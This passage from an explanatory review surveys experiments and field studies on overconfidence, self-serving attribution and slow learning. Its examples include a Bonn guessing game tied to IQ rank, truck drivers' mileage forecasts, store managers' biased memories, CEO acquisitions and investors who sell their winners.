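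Their result is an average, though, and confident people may still blame a partner more than unsure people do. With the reports from the earlier example, an unbiased student who is 90% sure of herself should respond to a bad report by lowering her teammate's chance from 50% to 21%, while one who is only 50% sure of herself should lower it to 30%. But if the confident student gives bad reports half weight, she lowers it only to 33%, which more than cancels the extra blame her confidence would otherwise put on the teammate.

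In some settings, people's beliefs about outside causes do shift with their own results. In *Performance Feedback Processing Is Positively Biased As Predicted by Attribution Theory*, participants rated how credible the emotions on moving faces looked, tried to identify the emotions, heard whether they were right, and then rated the faces again. The researchers found the predicted positive bias. People who misread a face can blame an unconvincing expression, and they may be right, so even an unbiased person would trust the face a little less. People also have little reason to hold on to their opinion of a stranger's expression.

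People may hold beliefs about the outside world as firmly as any belief about themselves. In *Ambiguous Attribution*, Alonso, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues (2026) studied voters who can't tell whether the regional or the central government is responsible for the quality of their healthcare. Voters assigned credit and blame according to party loyalty, except where the same party ran both governments. Those who were told the official quality of their healthcare revised their beliefs in the partisan direction. Alonso and colleagues show that unbiased voters with different starting beliefs would do the same, and that those beliefs are extremely hard to shift when responsibility is unclear. Neither government is part of the voter's self, but voters still keep one belief and revise the other to account for the news.

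Resistance to revising a belief may depend on how sure a person is of it, rather than on whether it is about herself. A manager might defend a deputy she has trusted for ten years as stubbornly as she defends her own record, and blame the new software. The students in Coutts and colleagues' experiment had no long history with their partners. They also had no boss demanding to know who was at fault, and real managers might be readiest to blame a colleague when they face that demand.

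In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, an experiment in Bonn, participants receive feedback that combines their rank on an IQ test with an external cause, a hidden state of the world. People have a good chance of freely revising their beliefs about an impersonal cause like this, so success in this experiment would not show that they learn about colleagues in the same way.

Coutts and colleagues recommend that companies reshuffle teams periodically so that employees can learn their own strengths and weaknesses. This fits Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's finding that changing settings eventually reduces overconfidence. But someone who discounts bad news about every new team will need to work with more teams before she questions her own ability.

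## Does a wrong self-belief make people learn the wrong thing?

In the model of Heidhues and colleagues, a manager who overrates herself blames her team, gives it less to do, gets worse results and then blames it more. An experiment can test for this spiral only if participants act on their conclusions, their actions affect their next results, and the researchers know each participant's true ability and the true state of the external cause. For *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Lorenz Götte and Marta Kozakiewicz designed a task that meets these conditions.

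### A hidden number and an IQ rank

In November 2017, 171 men, mostly students, took a ten-minute IQ test at the University of Bonn. The researchers invited only men because earlier work had found men more overconfident than women. They ranked each man by roughly the percentage of the group who had scored no higher than he had, but didn't tell him his rank. A week later, they used a betting task much like that of Mobius and colleagues to find out what percentage of the others each man thought he had beaten.

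The men then played six rounds of a guessing game. In each round they had four chances to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10, and after each guess they saw a payoff, with a tiny random error added:

payoff = 20 + 0.8 × (28.6 × rank + number − 0.48 × distance between guess and number).

Rank is a fraction here, so a man who beat half the group has a rank of 0.5. The formula has the same structure as the earlier delegation example. Rank corresponds to the manager's ability, the hidden number to the quality of her team, and the guess to how much she delegates. The penalty for a wrong guess is also nearly the same. The researchers told everyone to start by guessing 0, since positive and negative numbers were equally likely.

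Each man had 21 printed tables, one for each possible guess, so he didn't have to do algebra. The tables had ranks down the side, the possible hidden numbers along the top and payoffs in the cells. To find the hidden number, he took the table for his last guess, looked for his payoff in the row for his rank, and read off the number at the top of that column. He didn't know his rank, so he could use any row.

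Suppose a man's rank is 52.5%, he thinks it is 67.5%, and the hidden number is 0. If he always uses the row for 67.5%, this is what happens:

| Guess | Payoff he expects | Payoff he gets | Number his row suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4 | 32.0 | −3 |
| −3 | 33.0 | 30.9 | −5 |
| −5 | 31.4 | 30.1 | −6 |
| −6 | 30.6 | 29.7 | −7 |

If he had used the row for 52.5%, he would have found the right number immediately. He also has good evidence that he is in the wrong row. The hidden number stays the same throughout the round, but he reads −3 from his row after one guess and −5 after the next. No number in that row fits both payoffs. In the theory, random noise makes this contradiction hard to see, but here the feedback was almost exact. To keep sliding, a man had to both overrate himself and look only at his latest payoff.

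### More feedback, worse guesses

Of the men, 79 overestimated their rank, 79 underestimated it and 13 got it right. Guesses could have drifted for reasons unrelated to the theory, such as boredom, so Götte and Kozakiewicz made the later feedback useless in half the rounds. In those rounds, they based the payoffs shown after the second and third guesses on the first guess, and the men knew this. The table gives the average error of each guess compared with the first one. A negative figure means the guess was too low.

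| Group | Feedback | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | New after every guess | −3.7 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| Overconfident | Based on first guess only | −3.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Underconfident | New after every guess | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Underconfident | Based on first guess only | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Accurate | New after every guess | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

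Heidhues and colleagues predict this pattern. Overconfident men moved further from the truth when they got new feedback, and stopped moving when they didn't. Underconfident men guessed too high at first, and new feedback then corrected about half of their error. Men who judged themselves accurately found the correct number almost at once.

The spiral was small, because most of the overconfident men's error came from their first misreading. With new feedback, their error then grew from −3.7 to −4.5. Without it, their error shrank slightly, so new feedback made their guesses worse by about 1.2, two-thirds of what the model predicts. The fall between the third and fourth guesses was too small to be statistically reliable on its own. Overall, the overconfident men's errors were about 40% smaller than predicted, and the underconfident men's were 53% to 62% smaller. As the model predicts, men who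 overrated themselves more made larger errors. Each extra ten points by which a man overrated his rank went with a fourth guess about 0.76 lower.

### Self-beliefs that moved

The errors were smaller than predicted largely because the men revised their beliefs about themselves. After the six rounds, the overconfident men's average overestimate had fallen from 29.4 percentile points to 16.5, and the underconfident men's average underestimate had fallen from 20.2 to 6.0. Both groups had moved by 13 or 14 points, although the underconfident men started closer to the truth.

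Self-beliefs were not fixed, but almost 80% of the overconfident men still overrated themselves at the end. The game gave them a fairly good chance to learn, because a new hidden number in each round works like a new team.

Some of the change may be due to measurement error. A man who carelessly overstated his rank the first time would count as overconfident, and would probably give a more sensible answer the second time without having learned anything.

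The model does better if it allows for these changes. Götte and Kozakiewicz used each man's second guess in a round to infer the rank he seemed to be assuming. With those ranks, the model explained 73.5% of the variation in the third and fourth guesses, compared with 52.3% with the self-beliefs he had reported at the start. Part of that improvement would probably appear under any theory, since a person's second guess is a good predictor of his third. But the improvement also fits the idea that people misread the world based on what they currently believe about themselves, and that this belief slowly changes.

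### Who counted as overconfident

On average, the overconfident men thought they ranked at 61% and the underconfident men at 57%. Their actual ranks were 32% and 78%. The two groups had nearly the same opinion of themselves and differed mainly in how well they had done on the test.

A ten-minute test is a noisy measure of intelligence. A clever man who did badly on it would count as overconfident here, even if his general opinion of his intelligence was right. The experiment still tests the mechanism, because the payoffs depended on his rank in that test, which he did overrate. But like the students in the other laboratory experiments, he had no long-held opinion of his performance to defend.

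Two results count against the alternative explanation that low scorers spiraled because they were worse at using the tables. Adjusting for the men's ranks left the errors unchanged, and the same low scorers didn't drift in the rounds with useless feedback. The experiment is less informative about how long a spiral would last. Four guesses were nearly enough for the model to reach its resting point, but people given forty guesses might have noticed that their results were inconsistent.

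### The same game with a stranger's score

A year later, the researchers ran the game again with 155 men whose payoffs depended on somebody else's rank. Each man was paired with a participant from an earlier session who had taken the same test and reported the same opinion of himself. Each man in the new session then estimated his match's rank and played the game as before. If wrong expectations alone explained the results, it should make no difference whose rank the player had misjudged.

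Men who overrated the stranger also learned the wrong thing, so the mistake doesn't require vanity. But their final guesses were about 1.1 closer to the hidden number than those of men who overrated themselves. The difference was statistically reliable with or without adjustments for the men's test ranks and initial errors.

The researchers also counted how many men in each group held an accurate belief about the rank by the end.

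| Initial belief about the rank | Corrected it, own rank | Corrected it, stranger's rank | Is the difference reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 18% | 27% | Only after adjusting for the participant's own test rank |
| Too low | 30% | 18% | Weakly without adjustment, more clearly with it |

People who wanted to think well of themselves would show this pattern, giving up an unflattering mistake about themselves more readily than a flattering one. The adjustments matter because men who overrate their own rank are mostly low scorers, while men who overrate a stranger's rank have a more ordinary mix of scores. If the gaps arose because low scorers learn more slowly, adjusting for scores should have narrowed them. Instead the gap grew from 10 to 17 percentage points among men who started too high, and from 13 to 16 among those who started too low.

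These percentages come from small numbers of men, though. Among men who started too high, about 14 corrected a belief about themselves and about 20 corrected a belief about a stranger. The researchers also ran the two versions a year apart, so they could not assign men to them at random.

For underconfident people, these results fit the idea that people want to think well of themselves better than they fit self-verification, the theory that people want to confirm even a poor opinion of themselves. But self-verification concerns firmly held negative views, and the underconfident men here underestimated a good score but still thought they had beaten more than half the group. The results are a clearer problem for the model with a fixed self-belief, because these men's underestimate shrank by about 70% in a single session.

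### A test with a strict marker

The theory also covers a student who blames harsh marking for disappointing results and so stops working hard. Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, tested this case with 189 people from an online job site. Participants took five tests of eight verbal reasoning questions each. They knew that a computer would reject a fixed share of their correct answers, but not that the share was half, and they saw only their total marks.

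After each test, participants bid for the chance to take an extra test that would credit every correct answer and pay 20 cents for each. A bid of $1 suggests that a participant expects to get five answers right. If she has just received two marks, the researchers infer that she thinks the computer credits two in five correct answers, or 40%.

After one test, the 149 overconfident participants already seemed to think that the computer credited only about 31% of correct answers. This figure later dipped by about four percentage points but was back to about 31% after five tests, so a direct comparison of the first and last tests shows no downward spiral. Marray and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate the effect of each further round from the beliefs people already held. They estimated that the figure fell by about one percentage point per round, or five over the experiment.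 Overconfident participants also cut the time they spent on each test by about 14 seconds more per round than the others, although the difference was only weakly significant.

The measure of belief is questionable because it treats any gap between marks and bids as blame for the computer. Someone who thought she had been unlucky with the questions, and expected to do better next time, would seem to distrust the marking. But a small spiral isn't evidence against the theory here, since in the earlier example of a student who overrated his ability, the spiral added very little to his mistake.

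The theory predicts that underconfident people's beliefs about the marking will end up within a limited distance of the truth, and that this distance depends on how far they underrate themselves. Their beliefs should therefore bunch together over time. Marray and colleagues found no reliable sign of this, but the group had only 40 participants, some of whom had judged themselves accurately. People may also have cared little about their ability to answer questions from a practice book for British schoolchildren, which would have made their self-beliefs easier to revise.

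### People who had ruled out the truth

Most overconfident people in these experiments probably had some doubt about themselves. Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, looked for people who had none. Participants took a short IQ test and then split 100% across the five fifths of a group of 20, according to how likely they thought they were to rank in each. Of 124 participants, 42 put everything on fifths above their true one, and nobody put everything on fifths below it. If the 42 meant this literally, they had ruled out the truth as completely as the person with a fixed self-belief.

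Each participant then managed an investment project for 1,000 periods. The project's quality was an unknown number between 0 and 100, and the best investment was equal to that number. Results depended on the investment, the project's quality and the participant's IQ rank. To rule out errors in statistical reasoning, the researcher gave participants a running report of the best estimate of the project's quality for each rank they might have, and a calculator that combined these estimates using the beliefs about their rank that they typed in.

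Half the participants saw results from their own investments. The other half saw results from a fixed investment of 100, whatever they chose. Suppose a participant's rank score is 40, she is certain that it is 80, and the project's quality is 50. If she sees results from the fixed investment, she will eventually conclude that the quality is about 39. If she sees results from her own investments, she will invest less, get worse results, and eventually conclude that the quality is about 32. The spiral of lower investment and worse results therefore adds about 7 points to her error.

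Overconfident participants invested too little, and the shortfall grew as the experiment went on. But Özyılmaz didn't find a larger shortfall among people who learned from their own choices. They did better than the theory predicts, while those who saw results from the fixed investment ended up close to its prediction. Participants' reports about themselves help to explain this. An unbiased learner would have learned almost nothing about her rank from these results, yet overconfident participants became less overconfident, including those who had claimed to be certain. The change seemed larger among those who saw the results of their own choices, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

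The experiment had about 20 overconfident people in each half, so it could easily have missed a spiral of moderate size. The calculator may also have encouraged doubt, because participants had to state their beliefs about their rank before every decision and could see how much the answer mattered, whereas a manager who blames her team gets no such reminder. Still, if people who assign zero probability to the truth can later move towards it, they probably meant "very unlikely". A model that treats those zeros as exact will overstate how long their mistakes last.

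### A wrong inference and wasted effort

The Bonn experiment sorted people by how they happened to judge themselves, and overconfident people may differ from others in many ways. *Misguided Effort* (2025), by Christoph Drobner and Yeşim Orhun, avoids this problem by changing self-beliefs at random in an experiment that recruited 2,011 Americans online. Drobner and Orhun set out the design in advance in *The Dark Side of Overconfidence* (2023).

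Participants took either an easy or a difficult logic quiz, learned their scores, and estimated their chance of being in the top half of a group of four. Moore and Healy found that people tend to rank themselves too high on easy tasks. In a trial run, participants who took the easy quiz put their chance at 65% on average, and those who took the difficult one at 53%.

Two evaluators then paid each participant either $2 or nothing. One paid those in the top half and the other tossed a coin, but participants didn't know which was which. Only those who received $2 from one evaluator and nothing from the other went on to the next stage. Good and bad performers are equally likely to get this result, so it shouldn't change their self-belief.

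The payments tell people something about the evaluators. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that she is in the top half, although her real chance is 40%. If evaluator 1 paid her nothing, she will think it only 20% likely that he rewards performance, when she should think it 60% likely. In the next stage, she can decode up to 25 short texts for evaluator 1, who will pay ten cents for each one if he rewards performance and nothing if he doesn't. She will probably give up too early. If he had paid her $2, she would have been too optimistic about him and worked too hard. Overconfidence can therefore lead to too little or too much effort, depending on which evaluator paid.

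In the experiment, both overconfident and underconfident people drew the wrong conclusions about whether effort would be rewarded, and then chose the wrong amount of effort. Drobner describes overconfident participants who earned little at first as blaming low returns to effort and working less, while underconfident participants made the opposite mistake. The experiment is the best evidence that a wrong self-belief causes the initial misreading of the returns and that people act on it.

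The study can't show that a fixed self-belief is realistic, because its design gave participants no reason to revise theirs. It also doesn't test the spiral, because participants didn't get a series of results that their own mistakes had made worse.

### Why underconfident people might correct themselves more slowly

In Bonn, underconfident men corrected more of their error than overconfident men did. The opposite could happen in other settings, even with no difference in motives. *Rationally misplaced confidence* (Lemoine, 2024) shows that unbiased learners can lose overconfidence and underconfidence at different speeds when effort makes ability more productive. People who think they have high ability work harder, and their effort affects how much their results reveal about their ability.

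Suppose output equals effort times ability, plus noise. If someone doubles her effort and the noise stays the same, she learns as much about her ability from one result as she would have from four at her original effort. So if overconfident people work harder than underconfident people, overconfidence should fade sooner. But if extra effort makes results much more variable, perhaps because people take on riskier projects, overconfidence could last longer.

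People can also choose settings that reveal more or less about them. Someone who thinks she is good may look for a job that pays for performance, while someone who thinks she is bad may prefer one where pay depends on luck. Drobner and Orhun (2026), in *Misguided Inference and Asymmetric Correction*, plan to test whether such choices make overconfident people correct their self-beliefs more than underconfident people do. Their 2,000 participants will receive tokens from a manager who pays either for quiz performance or at random, and will say which kind they want for the next round. Half will get the manager they chose, and the other half will get one at random. Both managers will pay each person at the same average rate, so any difference in what people learn should come from what they believe about their manager.

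## Do wrong self-beliefs last outside the laboratory?

Heidhues and colleagues defend the assumption of a fixed self-belief partly by arguing that experienced people remain overconfident. Most participants in the experiments were new to their task, so the evidence for this argument has to come from drivers, shop managers and chief executives with years of results behind them. The argument holds only if these people actually overrate themselves and experience fails to correct them.

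### When most people rate themselves above average

In a survey by Svenson, 77% of Swedish participants thought they drove more safely than the median driver. Researchers often cite such figures as proof of overconfidence, since most people can't be better than the median. Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that unbiased people could produce the same figures.

Benoît and Dubra's working paper *Overconfidence?* (2007) gives an example with 150 drivers, of whom 50 have high skill, 50 medium and 50 low. Their chances of causing an accident in a given period are 0, 40% and 80% respectively. The drivers know these figures but not their own skill level.

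| Skill | Drivers | Cause no accident | Cause an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Medium | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Low | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 90 | 60 |

If 90 of 150 drivers have had no accident, and 50 of those 90 are in the top third for skill, a driver who knows this and has had no accident should think it 56% likely that she is in the top third. So 60% of the drivers rate themselves above average without any error in reasoning. With a difficult skill at which most people fail, most would rate themselves below average for the same reason.

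Benoît and Dubra argue that these surveys can't show that people misjudge themselves, but they don't claim that people judge themselves accurately. Better data, such as people's stated chances of being highly skilled, can show misjudgment. The 90 accident-free drivers put their chance of high skill at 56% and the other 60 put it at zero, which averages 33%, the true share. If people's stated chances of being in the top third averaged 50%, no information could justify that average.

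Another check requires only each person's best guess and true position. Among the 90 drivers who guess that their skill is high, high skill is more common than either medium or low skill. In 2013, Stephen Burks and colleagues applied this check to trainee truck drivers who had guessed which fifth of the group they would fall into on cognitive tests. Of those who scored in the bottom fifth for numeracy, 95% had placed themselves in the middle fifth or higher. According to *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022), errors this large rule out an unbiased population.

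Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) also found that people ranked themselves higher on easy quizzes than unbiased people who cared only about money would. But someone who enjoys betting on her own ability might make the same choices without misjudging it. Merkle and Weber's *True overconfidence* (2011) likewise concludes that rational information processing can't explain the pattern. So overconfidence about rank is real, at least on some tasks, though the surveys that made it famous are poor evidence for it.

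### Two years of mileage forecasts

Burks's truck drivers also took part in one of the longest studies of people's forecasts about their own work. Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, followed 895 new drivers for up to two years at a large American company that paid by the mile. Each week the drivers received a message on the truck's computer asking how many paid miles they expected to run in the next pay week, and their managers never saw the answers.

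At first the average forecast was about 500 miles too high, or about a quarter of the miles drivers actually covered. After 100 weeks it was still 150 to 200 miles too high. Individual drivers did not always err in the same direction, and they underpredicted in 35% of weeks.

Drivers answered only 28% of the messages, but the pattern was similar after Hoffman and Burks dropped those who never replied. It was also similar among drivers who stayed at least 75 weeks, so the error didn't shrink merely because the worst forecasters left. At a second company, the researchers offered some of 272 drivers up to $10 or $50 a week for accurate forecasts. Neither payment had a detectable effect. The estimates were precise enough to rule out the payments removing the whole error of about 250 miles, but not to rule out a moderate improvement.

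New truckers' high initial forecasts are easy to explain. People choose the job at which they expect to do best, so those who overestimate their prospects as truckers are more likely to become truckers. New drivers may also base their expectations on experienced drivers without allowing for those who failed and left. But two years of weekly results should have corrected either mistake.

To measure how slowly the drivers learned, Hoffman and Burks fitted a model in which a driver's forecast is a weighted average of his starting expectation and his average mileage so far. The weight on the starting expectation after *n* weeks is

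s² / (n × d² + s²),

where *d* is how much drivers differ in their lasting productivity and *s* is how much a driver thinks his own mileage varies from week to week. They estimated *d* at 292 miles, and the true weekly variation at 708. The drivers learned as if it were 1,673. The table applies these estimates to a driver who begins 674 miles too high, the model's estimate of the average starting error.

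| Weeks of results | Error left if he learns at the correct speed | Error left at the estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 674 | 674 |
| 20 | 153 | 419 |
| 50 | 71 | 267 |
| 100 | 37 | 167 |

The drivers were therefore learning, but much too slowly. The figure of 1,673 is better read as a measure of how slowly they learned than as something they believed, because a driver who believed it and averaged 2,000 miles a week would expect to drive less than zero miles in about one week in nine.

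Drivers who learn slowly from their mileage are not necessarily slow to learn about themselves, because weekly mileage also depends on weather, traffic, loading times and the loads the company assigns. Hoffman and Burks leave open whether drivers overrated their own skill or were too optimistic about conditions on the road.

This ambiguity matters when testing for a fixed self-belief, because the person in Heidhues and colleagues' model eventually predicts his results correctly. A driver who is certain that he is excellent would blame his low mileage on bad loads and lower his forecasts to match it. So forecasts that are still too high after two years aren't a sign of a fixed self-belief, and the fall in the error doesn't prove that drivers came to think less of themselves.

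The drivers' decisions to quit also fit badly with models in which overconfident people leave too soon. Among drivers with the same average mileage so far, those who forecast 100 more miles were about 6% less likely to quit in a given week. Hoffman and Burks think this is because drivers overrated their prospects in this job more than their prospects elsewhere. In a simulation without overconfidence, drivers were about 5% better off, but many more quit. The company's profit per driver fell from $4,099 to $1,142, so it would have had little financial reason to correct its drivers.

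Nobody told the drivers how their forecasts compared with their results, which may be part of why the error lasted. At the second company, the researchers told some drivers that truckers tend to be overconfident. Their forecasts came down somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade with time.

### Store managers and their last ranking

Huffman and colleagues found overconfidence among the store managers of a food and drink chain, and poor feedback can't explain it. Every quarter the company ranks the managers on profits, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's review, and pays them bonuses based on the ranking. Each manager receives the full ranking and discusses it with a superior.

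In a late 2015 study, 239 managers guessed which fifth of the ranking they would reach that quarter, with about $22 for a correct guess. Of those whose guesses the researchers could compare with the result, 47% guessed too high and 17% too low. On average, the guesses were 0.6 of a fifth too high.

This gap alone doesn't overcome Benoît and Dubra's objection. Huffman and colleagues applied the test that the truck drivers had failed, and the managers passed it. The researchers therefore used the company's records to work out what each manager should have predicted from her past rankings. In the 77 cases with enough history for their main comparison, 48% of managers were more optimistic than their record justified and 21% were less optimistic.

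Managers might know something that the records don't show, such as a new office block opening next door. To allow for this, Huffman and colleagues built a model of an unbiased manager and added whatever private information would best explain the guesses. The share of overconfident managers fell only from 45% to 43%.

Managers with at least two years in the job did no better, guessing the correct fifth 35% of the time, compared with 36% for those with less experience. In the researchers' model, two years of rankings would be enough to correct even a very inflated starting belief. This compares different managers at one moment, whereas the trucking study followed the same people, so the result could arise if overconfident managers stayed longer. Huffman and colleagues found no sign that they were more likely to stay.

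The managers' memories are a possible explanation. The researchers asked them to recall their rank from the second quarter, which they had learned about two months earlier, and paid them for getting within ten places. 56% remembered a rank more than ten places better than the real one, and 24% remembered one more than ten places worse. The average error was more than 30 places, in a company with about 300 stores. Managers at the top of the ranking remembered it accurately. Managers were also more accurate, and flattered themselves less, when recalling a score that reflected the whole area's results. This suggests that they wanted to think well of themselves rather than that they were generally optimistic.

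Managers who remembered a flattering rank were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next one. They may have been overconfident because they had forgotten bad news, as people did in Zimmermann's experiment. But the influence could also run the other way, since a manager who thinks well of herself and has half forgotten her rank will naturally guess that it was good. The researchers measured memory and confidence on the same day, so they can't tell which came first.

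Huffman and colleagues could statistically reject their models without biased memory, but not the one that included it. Part of this success comes from the model's extra flexibility, since it assigns each manager to whichever of three types best matches that manager's guess. To check for this, the researchers put everyone in the worst-fitting type, and the model still came closer to the guesses than the versions without biased memory.

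The study also provides evidence on the spiral in which an overconfident manager delegates too little and gets worse results. In an exploratory analysis, overconfident managers hired fewer assistant managers and gave employees less discretion in an experiment on delegation, but their stores performed no worse. They may have delegated less because they thought they could do the work better themselves, without having lowered their opinion of their staff.

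### Chief executives who keep buying companies

Among experienced people, Heidhues and colleagues mention chief executives most. Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, studied how the stock market reacted when chief executives announced acquisitions. According to Newswise's summary of the study, *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*, the deals took place between 1980 and 2002. An executive's first deal had essentially no effect on the company's value, but later deals lowered it by 1.5% on average.

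Executives whose earlier deals had done well were more likely to buy another company, but their later deals still lost value. Billett and Qian suggest that deals probably turn out well or badly by chance, and that lucky executives take the credit and become overconfident. Executives also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before their first, which suggests that they believed in those deals and weren't simply expanding the company at the shareholders' expense.

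This pattern is closer to Gervais and Odean's model, in which success inflates a trader's self-belief, than to one with fixed self-beliefs. If early success makes executives overconfident, their self-beliefs can change, at least upward.

The falling returns have other possible explanations. Billett and Qian also found that investors use an executive's record to anticipate later deals, and that share prices reflect those deals before they are announced. Suppose that after a good first deal, investors think a second is 75% likely and expect it to add 2% to the company's value. The share price will already have risen by 1.5%. If the second deal is worth only 0.5%, its announcement lowers the price by 1%, even though the deal adds value. A company may also buy the most suitable targets first, so that later deals are worse whatever the executive thinks of herself.

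In *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, Petmezas and Doukas also interpret lower returns on later deals as the result of self-serving attribution. But one of their two measures of overconfidence is whether the executive has made several deals, which assumes much of what they set out to show. Neither study asked executives what they thought of their own ability or why they thought their earlier deals had succeeded.

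### Investors who count the wrong results

Gödker and colleagues think private investors judge themselves by the shares they have sold, even though they can check their returns at any time. To test this, the researchers linked a survey of 1,479 clients of a Dutch financial institution to the clients' 2019 trading records.

On average these investors thought they had done better than 55.7% of the institution's clients, and the true figure was 54.7%, so as a group they were hardly overconfident. But investors who had sold more shares at a profit than at a loss ranked themselves higher than others with the same actual performance, by about 0.36 percentile points for each extra profitable sale. The effect was nearly twice as large for the sales they remembered. It is still small, and it could arise because people who like to think well of themselves both sell their winners and rate themselves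 highly.

To test whether the sales themselves raise confidence, the researchers ran an online experiment with 301 Americans. Participants chose 18 stocks over two rounds, trying to pick the ones most likely to rise. During each round the computer sold some of their stocks, winners for one randomly selected group and losers for the other. Everyone could see the gains and losses on the stocks they still held.

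The two groups were about equally good at the task, picking 5.80 and 5.76 of the better stocks on average. Yet those whose winners the computer had sold were more confident that they would outperform most other people if they played again. In a second experiment, they also went on to buy more risky stocks and were more likely to buy too many.

Random assignment makes this the clearest causal evidence among the studies of investors and managers, though it comes from the laboratory half of the project. The mechanism could also operate for years in someone who habitually sells her winning investments. Her self-belief could still change, since a few minutes of trading were enough to change participants' self-beliefs in the experiment.

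Biased memory may also help wrong self-beliefs last. *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (Fernbach and Walters, 2021) reports three studies with about 900 investors. In two of them, investors recalled their most important recent trades and then looked up the actual returns. They remembered the returns as higher than they were, and those with larger errors were more overconfident and traded more. Inflating remembered returns and forgetting bad trades were each separately associated with overconfidence. As with the store managers' memories, these correlations don't show whether biased memory causes overconfidence or the reverse.

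### Telling the causes apart

Field studies can show that people go on expecting too much of themselves. Showing why is harder, because different causes can produce similar forecasts.

| Why the error lasts | What happens to forecasts | Further evidence of this cause | Closest field evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People give each result too little weight | The error shrinks slowly | They remember their results correctly but learn little from them | Truck drivers |
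| People forget bad results | The error can last indefinitely | They remember results as better than they were | Store managers, investors |
| People judge themselves by the wrong results | The error lasts as long as the habit | Their confidence follows the misleading score | Investors who sell winners |
| The self-belief is fixed and people blame something else | Forecasts become accurate in a stable setting | Their opinion of the team, store or market falls | None of these studies |

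Even the explanations in the first two rows are hard to separate without a test of memory. Hoffman and Burks point out that a driver who forgets or ignores bad weeks will look much like one who thinks each week is weak evidence about him. Their estimate of slow learning describes how the drivers' forecasts changed, which several habits of mind could explain.

Evidence for the last row would have to come from people who change settings. Almost half of the store managers had moved between stores at least once. A manager with a fixed self-belief who has learned to expect poor rankings at one store should become too optimistic again when she moves, because she thinks she has left the problem behind. A manager who has slowly lowered her opinion of herself should keep some of that lower expectation after a move. Huffman and colleagues asked for forecasts only once, so they couldn't compare a manager's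 forecasts before and after a move.
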